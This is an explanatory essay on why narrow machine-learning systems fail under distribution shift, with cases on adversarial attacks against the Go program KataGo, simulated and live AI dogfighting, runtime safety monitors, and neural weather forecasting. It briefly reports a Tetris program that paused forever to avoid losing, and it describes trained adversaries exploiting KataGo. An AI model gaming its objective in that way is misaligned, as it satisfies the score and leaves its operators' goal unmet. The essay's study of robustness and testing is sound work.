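# Where narrow machine-learning systems fail on open-ended problems, and how to test them

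## What a narrow system learns, and why it fails in new conditions

In machine learning, developers make a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Most such programs are *narrow systems*, meaning their developers trained them for a single task. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into wanted and unwanted, but it cannot translate a message or check the sums in it.

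A *general-purpose model* is trained broadly enough to attempt many tasks. Most are large language models, which learn to predict the next word across enormous quantities of text. A familiar example is a chatbot that can draft a letter to the landlord and explain fractions to a child. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) defines the term similarly, as AI systems that can do many different tasks, like writing, coding or translating. An *open-ended problem* is a task for which nobody can list in advance the situations that may come up, the acceptable answers or the measure of success. Planning a family's move abroad is open-ended, unlike playing noughts and crosses.

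General-purpose models now do a good deal of open-ended work, but many of the systems that armed forces, hospitals and carmakers use are still narrow. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes the American military's AI as mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Maven, the military's best-known targeting system, has relied mainly on computer vision (software that picks out objects in images) and added large language models only recently. Outside the military, language models are also largely absent from uses where a failure could injure someone, according to the researchers Narayanan and Kapoor, cited in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), because developers struggle to anticipate, and so test for, the variety of conditions the models would meet.

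Carchidi also thinks the old distinction between "narrow" and "general" systems now looks quaint. This is partly right, since one product can contain both. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) compare Palantir's MetaConstellation, a military data platform that combines image models, text analysis and a plain-English query box, with Clearview AI's face-recognition software. They conclude that a criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another. That is a good reason to consider systems case by case, and to begin with the statistics they all share.

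### Training as the lowering of an average

Training starts from a sample of $n$ examples. Each pairs an input $x_i$, say an aerial photograph, with the correct output $y_i$, say "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The program $f$ contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a loss function $\ell$ puts a figure on how bad each of its answers is. The training procedure changes the parameters a little at a time so as to bring down the average loss on the sample:

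$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. As the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains, it stands in for a quantity that developers want and cannot compute, the expected loss over the whole population of cases from which the sample came. If $P$ is the probability distribution of that population, the expected loss is

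$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R_P(f)$ is the probability that the system errs on a new case from $P$. The procedure includes no definition of a vehicle and selects rules only by their average loss, so any rule that lowers the average is acceptable.

To check the result, developers usually split their data at random before training, fit the system to one part and measure its error on the other. The error on the held-out part is an estimate of $R_P(f)$ and of nothing else. In service, the cases come from a different source, the conditions of use, with a distribution $Q$, and the error that matters to the user is

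$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

The held-out score is a reasonable estimate of this second quantity if $Q$ is the same as $P$. Machine-learning practitioners routinely assume this, but a random split cannot test it, because both halves of the data share any peculiarities of the collection process.

*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a case from its writers' own experience, in which a startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients but found it hard to get blood from healthy men of the same age, so it asked university students to donate. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, even on held-out samples, because the students differed from the patients in age, hormone levels, diet, drinking and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Those differences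 would not have helped a doctor tell a sick sixty-year-old from a healthy one.

### Three kinds of shift

The general name for a difference between $P$ and $Q$ is *distribution shift*. What a developer can do about it depends on which part of the distribution moved. The probability of seeing input $x$ together with outcome $y$ factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y\mid x)\,P(x) = P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

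In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) used this factoring to clarify terminology, since earlier papers had used the same word for different things.

*Covariate shift* occurs when the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes but the relation between input and outcome, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a system might learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then have to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the images look different.

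*Prior probability shift*, or label shift, is a change in how often each outcome occurs, $P(y)$, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. Diagnosis is the standard example because diseases cause symptoms. During an outbreak, more people have the illness, but their symptoms are much the same as before. A system trained at a clinic where half the patients were ill will diagnose the illness too often at one where 1% are.

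*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so that the same input calls for a different answer. This happens when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, or when a system trained in one American region is used in another that has a different word for a soft drink. Moreno-Torres and colleagues judged this the hardest of the three shifts. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) explains that it is hard because $P(y\mid x)$ is what a system of this kind is built to estimate. Concept shift can also be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, the images would look the same as before, but all the system's answers would be wrong. The relation can also change at the same time as the inputs or the outcome frequencies. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combinations were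 rarer and considered them impossible to solve.

### A detector in desert and in snow

A small invented example shows how much covariate shift can do even when nothing about the system changes. Suppose a vehicle detector gives the right answer on 95% of desert scenes and 40% of snow scenes. Its developers collected most of their images in the desert, so their test set is 90% desert and 10% snow. The score is

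$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 89.5\%$$

The buyer takes it to a place where 70% of the scenes have snow:

$$0.3 \times 95\% + 0.7 \times 40\% = 56.5\%$$

In the notation above, $R_P$ is 10.5% and $R_Q$ is 43.5%, and both figures are correct. Accuracy falls by 0.55 percentage points for each extra percentage point of snow, so the 89.5% on the data sheet depends on both the detector and the developers' photo collection.

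The same arithmetic explains why the detector was so bad in snow. Only a tenth of the developers' images had snow, so raising snow accuracy from 40% to 60% would have improved their score by only 2 points. The same improvement would raise the buyer's score by 14 points. A procedure that lowers the average over $P$ gains little from improving on cases that are rare in $P$.

If the developers know where the detector will be used, they can correct for this by weighting each training example by how common its type is in use divided by how common it is in the sample, $Q(x)/P(x)$. Snow scenes would get a weight of $0.7/0.1 = 7$ and desert scenes $0.3/0.9 = 1/3$. To calculate these weights, the developers need to know the new mix, or at least have unlabelled images from the new place to estimate it from. The sample must also include some snow scenes. Without any, the weight would be $0.7/0$, which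 is undefined, and there would be no snow examples to apply it to.

### Shortcut learning

Rarity is one explanation of the 40%. Another is that the detector never learned to recognise vehicles. If moving vehicles in the desert images nearly always trailed dust, a rule based on dust would score well there and be useless in snow. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used the term *shortcut* for a rule that does well on standard tests but fails to carry over to harder conditions. They argued that many separately reported failures of neural networks (programs made of layers of simple connected units, whose connection strengths are the parameters) were instances of shortcut learning.

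In a simple experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the shapes in other positions. It had learned to classify the pictures by position alone.

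At least three rules fit the training pictures perfectly: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A person would pick shape without thinking about it, but nothing in the data favours that choice, so no test on similar data could have shown which rule the network had learned. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image, could not have learned to go by position. Shortcuts therefore depend on the network's design as well as the data, which is mildly encouraging because developers control the design.

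Cues in real data are subtler. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that found pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and could then guess reasonably well whether a patient had pneumonia from that hospital's overall rate.

### Underspecification

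D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two systems with the same data, design and training procedure often have different faults, so bad data can't be the only cause. They call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many different predictors with about the same $R_P$. If those predictors differ in $R_Q$, which one the developers get is a matter of luck.

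An epidemic model shows how two versions of a model can fit the same data but make different predictions. In the early weeks, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine this difference, but not the values of $\beta$ and $D$ themselves. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 4$ and $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 10$ both give growth of 0.25 a day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But infections later peak at about 15% of the population with the first pair of values and about 36% with the second. Fitting the same early data more carefully would not show which pair is right.

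D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a network's starting state. On ordinary test photographs they performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its rank on the pixelated ones.

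The collapse in the average is ordinary distribution shift, but the spread between copies is the new finding. It means that a hospital or an army that validates one trained copy learns less about the next copy than it might think, even if the supplier changed nothing on purpose. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar spread among ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test.

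### Whether newer models still do this

Both papers date from 2020, and models have grown much larger since. Scale does help. D'Amour and colleagues had already tested a larger classifier, pretrained on a far bigger image collection, and it classified 55.5% of the pixelated photographs correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. But copies of the larger classifier still varied much more on some corrupted images than on clean ones.

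Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that shortcuts persist in models with much broader training. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten models that turn microscope images of tissue into numerical descriptions on which other software can build. For each image, they took the 50 others with the most similar descriptions and counted how many showed the same cancer type and how many came from the same medical centre. Matches for cancer type outnumbered matches for medical centre in only one of the ten models, by 1.2 to 1. A simple classifier could identify the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy from the worst-affected model's descriptions. This is the same problem as in the earlier pneumonia example. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later analysis of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues, which found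 none fully robust, although those with more training data tended to do better.

The cue can be invisible to people. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. In ordinary web data, these traces correlate with subject matter. Photographs of football, for example, tend to come from longer lenses than photographs of plots of land. To show cause and effect, they recompressed the ImageNet training pictures so that each category had its own compression setting, and varied how strictly the pairing held. As the pairing became stricter, the networks became more sensitive to compression and, at the stricter settings, clearly worse at recognising objects in the original test pictures. Accuracy rose on test pictures compressed to the same scheme as the training set, so a developer who tested only on that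 kind of data would have seen the product steadily improve.

They also found remedies that work at least in part. Randomly blurring training images, shifting their colours and turning some grey cut the sensitivity by a large factor. A correction aimed at one kind of trace also reduced sensitivity to others. Shortcuts are also becoming easier to find. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) presents an automatic search that needed no human inspection to find misleading cues for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a standard image model.

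Underspecification also remains a problem. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical-imaging models in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In their main experiments, all but two of the models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. Yet the share of cases on which a group did not agree unanimously ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for one on breast ultrasound. For those patients, the diagnosis would depend on which copy the hospital installed. The 50% figure may partly reflect differences in quality, because accuracy gaps of up to 16 points in breast ultrasound were still too small to count as significant. Improving accuracy was the most effective way to reduce disagreement. The share of unanimous cases rose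 by 10 to 13 points where a larger network was 4.4 points more accurate, but hardly changed where it was no more accurate. A system can also abstain by passing a case to a doctor when the copies disagree.

General-purpose models do not necessarily fail as narrow ones do, because a broader $P$ leaves fewer cases outside it. But $P$ still differs from $Q$. For a language model, the differences can include new dialects, laws, software tools or hostile styles of prompting, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

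### Three sources of openness

So far, $Q$ has been a fixed distribution that developers could in principle sample, and $\ell$ has been a loss that they could write down. In open-ended problems, one or more of these conditions fail, and the remedy depends on which ones fail.

*Unseen inputs* are cases to which $P$ gives no weight at all, as in the detector's $0.7/0$. *Environment and Distribution Shift* mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the frame, because the training set had none. More data would have fixed that failure, but a problem with no complete list of situations always has more unseen inputs. The usual answer is to restrict the system to an *operating domain*, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. Steckler notes, for example, that driverless-car companies keep their vehicles to roads they have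 validated.

*People who adapt or deceive* make $Q$ depend on the system itself. In a hypothetical example from the same textbook chapter, a lender learns from its model that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in trainers default. Once the lender acts on this, every applicant wears Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict repayment as they did in the original data. Spammers deliberately change their messages to get past spam filters, and Steckler expects an enemy to alter the ground to fool a drone. Collecting more of the same kind of data doesn't help, because the opponent responds to whatever the system has already learned.

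*Goals that nobody can score* leave the choice of $\ell$ in doubt, so developers must train on a substitute. A system can then do well on the substitute while failing at the intended goal. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program for the falling-block game Tetris that learned to pause the game for ever, and so never lost. That mistake was easy to spot and correct because Tetris has a points counter. There is no such counter for a good essay or a sound campaign plan, and informed people disagree about which of two attempts is better.

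The cases below run roughly from closed to open. Go has fixed rules and an exact result, and simulated air combat comes close to that, though both involve an opponent. Weather forecasts don't affect the weather, and the next day's measurements show how accurate they were. Hospitals and public roads bring unfamiliar inputs, and staff, patients and drivers respond to what the machine does. The order is loosest in the middle, where forecasts of how someone's life will go are easy to score once the years have passed but hard to get right for other reasons. Image recognition in war adds an enemy with strong reasons to hide, and battle planning also adds situations without precedent and a goal that can't be reduced to a number.

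## Systems trained in simulation: Go programs and AI fighter pilots

Go is a nearly closed problem. Of the sources of openness described above, it has only one, the opponent. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Both players see the whole board, and a computer can score the result exactly. A program can also generate as much training data as its developers need by playing against itself.

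### How KataGo learns

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reported that KataGo learned only from games against itself and overtook ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors.

KataGo is built around a neural network with two main outputs. For any board position, the policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. KataGo combines these with a search that follows likely moves and successive replies, using the network to evaluate the position at the end of each line. Programmers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of lines explored before each move.

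The search's move is usually better than the network's first guess, so training adjusts the policy output towards that move. It also adjusts the value output towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. KataGo's network plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search, but is much stronger than the best humans when it searches with 4,096 visits a move.

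### An opponent trained to beat one program

There was some reason to think such a program would be hard to exploit. Idealised versions of self-play settle on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and training should expose any easy trick, since the program's own copy could use it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

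The adversary used KataGo's methods with two changes. It learned from games against KataGo instead of against itself, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to a full-strength KataGo and learn little, so they started it against an early, weak version, then moved it on to stronger versions and deeper search.

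A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

So they trained another, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version at 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical fix, since it still loses most games at ten million visits, where each move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

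The new adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails on larger groups. If so, the rule is a shortcut like those in the previous section, and years of self-play did not remove it.

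Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine free stones. A human professional with that head start would beat almost anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs. An attacker can therefore find a weakness in a freely available program and use it against a program that isn't freely available.

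### Why average strength says little about the worst case

Let $L(f,\pi)$ be the probability that program $f$ loses to opponent $\pi$. A rating or a match record reflects the average over the opponents that the program happens to meet:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}\left[L(f,\pi)\right]$$

Someone who wants to beat the program cares about the largest value instead:

$$\max_{\pi} L(f,\pi)$$

A Go program's average loss rate can be close to 0 even if its loss rate against one opponent is 1. Suppose one opponent in 10,000 knows the ring trick and always wins with it. This adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the average, which nobody would notice in a rating.

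Self-play has a similar weakness. It improves play in the positions that copies of the program reach, and two copies that misjudge rings in the same way are unlikely to build one and attack it. In effect, the adversary chooses the distribution $Q$ after the program has finished learning from $P$.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began training it against ring attacks by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where one was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even though the network used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against that network, the adversary won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

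Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, each time training new attackers against the defended program. The first was KataGo's own remedy of training on hand-made positions, with more than twice as much of this training as before. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which they alternately trained an attacker to beat the program and the program to beat the attacker. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This should have fixed the ring problem if local pattern detectors were to blame for it.

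| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 network) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024 network) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
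| Nine-round arms race | Ring, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from taking stones back. The ring attacks were mostly variations on the earlier one, with a longer ring or a smaller group of stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed on the next.

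The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the table almost stopped winning once the program searched more. *Beyond the Board*, a plainer account of the same research, adds that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. People also found the attack harder to carry out. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of games, includes a win by Pelrine over that network in March 2024, but KataGo was limited to a single visit. With more visits, the attack requires precision that is difficult for humans to learn.

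Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In their arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. They think that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, and that training against a varied population of opponents might uncover weaknesses that self-play misses. Both ideas are plausible, but Go is an unusually easy place to try them because there are few possible moves and the program is already far better than people. The transformer result also makes it hard to attribute the weaknesses to one network design, and leaves self-play itself as a likely cause.

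### A dogfight with perfect information

Air combat is faster and messier than Go, but the first well-known contest between a machine-learning pilot and a human took place in a simulation that was close to a game. In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered programs, or *agents*, that flew simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one fights at close range. The winning agent, Falco, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, five fights to none.

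Developers trained the leading agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours actions that bring more reward. DeMay, White and colleagues, who helped run the contest, explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) that dogfighting suited this method because the simulator ran much faster than real time and the fixed rules translated easily into rewards. Heron trained Falco on at least 4 billion examples, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential for Teaming with Humans*. Falco's opponents were a league of 102 agents with different rewards, designs and ways of controlling the aircraft, a more varied group than KataGo's opponents.

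The simulation helped Falco by giving it exact data on the position and motion of both aircraft, whereas a real fighter has to estimate its opponent's position from sensors. This precision mattered because an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, rather than by firing a gun. The cone is only about 52 feet across at its far end, roughly the length of an F-16, so an error of half a degree in the target's estimated direction could cause a miss. Banger saw similar information through a virtual-reality headset, but had to read it off a display. On the other hand, the simulation spared Banger the strong physical forces of hard turns.

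Relaxed safety rules also helped Falco. In training, American fighter pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take shots from nearly head-on. According to the Center for Public Integrity, keeping apart prevents collisions and, in combat, keeps a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range from flying into the wreckage. The simulation did not enforce these limits, and both aircraft routinely broke them, but only Banger had years of habits built around them. Falco won the first four fights with quick shots as the aircraft met, the kind pilots learn to avoid.

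The trials never removed these advantages one at a time, so nobody can say how many of the five wins depended on each. DeMay and colleagues acknowledged "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), program manager Dan Javorsek described the AI as consistently beating a human "in this limited environment".

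Banger tried to find a weak spot. In earlier rounds, Heron's agents had flown below the minimum altitude in nearly half of defensive situations, so he fought the last round at low altitude. Heron had spent the months before the final fixing that fault, and Falco won again. This is mildly reassuring, but it was one pilot's attempt over a few minutes. Nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat Falco, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo, so the score is evidence of how Falco performs in typical fights but very little evidence of how it performs in the worst case.

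### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme tested machine-learning agents in real flight. It had planned to try them on small drones first, but skipped that step because the Air Force already had a suitable aircraft, the X-62A, also called VISTA. This is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. A safety pilot was on board to take over if needed.

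In December 2022 four developers flew different agents on the X-62A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. Ryan Hefron, who then ran the programme, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). These differences are ordinary distribution shift, because the agent learns whatever works under the equations that the simulator's designers wrote for how an aircraft responds.

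The team then revised the software between flights, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 test flights by September 2023. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes almost daily reprogramming of the agents. In September the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and working up to nose-to-nose passes. At 1,200 miles per hour, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, four times the 500-foot limit that the simulated aircraft had ignored. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

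The win in the simulator quickly led to software that worked in the air, but on its own it would have been a poor guide to what would happen there. The software that flew in September 2023 had been repeatedly corrected against a real aircraft, and the tests were easier in some ways than a fight. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A still lacked real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air-to-air combat.

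The clean safety record is also short. Suppose, generously, that all 21 flights had tested one unchanged system and none had needed an intervention. A system that needed one on every eighth flight, on average, would still achieve this about 6% of the time:

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{21} \approx 0.06$$

In fact, the software kept changing, so even this calculation flatters the evidence.

### What the runtime monitor guarantees

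As well as its pilots, the X-62A has a *runtime monitor* to protect it, a separate, simpler mechanism that checks a learned component in use and overrides it at set limits. According to The Air Current, engineers first proved this system of "safety trips" in the late 1990s, and it monitors more than 200 limits. The aircraft's 2022 upgrade for machine learning left the system unchanged. This arrangement is sensible because nobody had to understand the neural network to trust the trips.

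A trip acts once a limit is reached. Newer monitors correct a command gradually as the aircraft gets closer to the limit. Let $h$ be a margin of safety, say the height above a minimum altitude, so that the aircraft is safe while $h \geq 0$. The monitor allows only commands that keep the margin from shrinking too fast:

$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. If the AI's command $u_{\text{AI}}$ meets the condition, it goes through untouched. If not, the monitor substitutes the nearest command that does:

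$$u^* = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{AI}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(u) \geq -\alpha h$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the minimum may descend at up to 100 feet per second, and one 100 feet above it at up to 10 feet per second. Even if the AI always tries to descend as fast as possible, the margin shrinks as $h_0 e^{-0.1t}$, where $h_0$ is the starting margin, and never reaches zero. Engineers call such a function $h$ a *control barrier function*. Real aircraft cannot change their rate of descent instantly, so practical versions must also account for the delay.

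*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a monitor of this type in a simulation of the X-62A. A neural network held the aircraft on course towards another one, and the monitor had to steer it away. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a team flew such a monitor, called Guardrails, on the real X-62A in September 2024. The monitor passed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots tried to push the aircraft past its limits. Human pilots gave the commands in those flights, not a learned agent, though the mathematics does not depend on where a bad command comes from.

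To guarantee safety, the monitor needs accurate measurements, a good enough model of how the aircraft responds, and enough room and control power to recover. To prevent collisions, it also needs reasonable assumptions about what the other aircraft can do. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for flight tests of a neural network with a monitor, assumed daytime flights in a two-aircraft formation, with every scenario planned beforehand and no adversary. A guarantee under those assumptions does not necessarily hold in combat.

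A monitor also doesn't make the learned component better at its job. It can keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude while the agent loses the fight or follows the wrong target. The passing rule that Wang and colleagues added to KataGo was a similar, small monitor. It was easy to write because somebody had already seen the program fail by passing too early. The rule blocked that failure completely, but the next adversary beat the patched program in 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits by capturing rings of stones.

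### How officials judged the flights

Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, called the 2023 flights "a transformational moment" and flew in the X-62A in May 2024. James Valpiani, the commandant of the Test Pilot School, said the team had shown that such flights could be done safely and responsibly. These were the people responsible for the programme, but their main claim was fairly modest. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that focusing on dogfighting "misses the point", because it was chosen so that the school could start testing learned systems in flight.

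Neither the Air Force Research Laboratory nor DARPA said who won the real dogfights (The Washington Times, 2024). When reporters asked, Hefron said the purpose was to establish a way to test AI agents safely (Defense One, 2024). There is good evidence that the program did this, but the published results do not show whether the agents fight better than human pilots in real aircraft.

### Autonomous combat aircraft in 2026

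Since then, testers have begun to remove the simulator's advantages. In April 2026 an agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights and describes a move from simulated target data to real sensor data. Using real sensor data takes away the perfect information that Falco had, but steering into position behind or near a target is a smaller task than winning a fight. According to The Aviationist (2026), the company has also tested agents that evade missiles, and its engineers could update those agents within hours and feed lessons from the flights back into the simulation.

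The Air Force is also preparing more aircraft for such tests. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that the Air Force has begun flying F-16s modified so that AI agents can control them.

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril, before making its final choice of software. These uncrewed jets, which officials call semi-autonomous, will fly alongside crewed fighters, and the Air Force expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. Earlier in the year General Atomics paused its tests after one of its aircraft crashed, then resumed them, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026). The crash alone does not show whether the software was at fault. Three companies are competing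 to supply the mission software, and the Air Force plans to name its main supplier by summer 2027, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

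## Weather forecasts by neural networks

Weather forecasters face no opponent like KataGo's adversary, and they soon learn how accurate each forecast was. These advantages help explain why the European and American weather centres have both included neural-network forecasts in their official services since 2025. Both centres still run physical models alongside them.

### How a network steps the atmosphere forward

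A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. A supercomputer solves the equations of fluid motion and heat for every box to predict conditions a short time later, then repeats the process from there. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which many meteorologists consider the best model of this type.

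A neural-network model also moves the atmosphere forward in steps, but a learned function replaces the equations. Let $x(t)$ be the state of the atmosphere at time $t$, meaning the temperature, wind, pressure and so on at every grid point. The network $M$, with parameters $\theta$, computes the state a few hours later:

$$x(t+\Delta t) = M(x(t),\theta)$$

FourCastNet, one of the first such models, uses 20 variables and a step of six hours. A ten-day forecast therefore takes 40 steps, each starting from the previous step's output. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, the Chinese model Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) use different network designs but also build each step on the previous one.

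The training examples come from *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that scientists make by running a physical model and repeatedly correcting it towards old observations. Most developers use ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, from 1979 to about 2017. Each example pairs the state of the atmosphere at one time with its state a few hours later, and the usual loss is the squared difference between the network's prediction and the later state. At six-hour intervals, these four decades provide fewer than 60,000 snapshots of the globe, and very few of them contain a violent hurricane.

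Physical equations still hold in unprecedented weather, although a physical model has to approximate anything smaller than its grid boxes, such as individual clouds. A neural network relies only on its fit to past weather, and can even forecast negative rainfall. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes an extra final layer that keeps such quantities within physical limits.

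The main attraction of neural networks is that they use much less energy. ECMWF (2025) estimates that AIFS uses about 1,000 times less per forecast than its physical model. But the networks still depend on physical models for their training data and for the starting state of each new forecast. Daryl Kleist of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) attributed much of the new models' skill to this training data (Jacobs, *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*).

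### How forecasters keep score

Developers of weather models train on earlier years and test on later ones instead of splitting the data at random. Once a model is in service, each day provides new cases from the conditions of use, so forecasters can measure $R_Q$ directly instead of assuming that it equals $R_P$.

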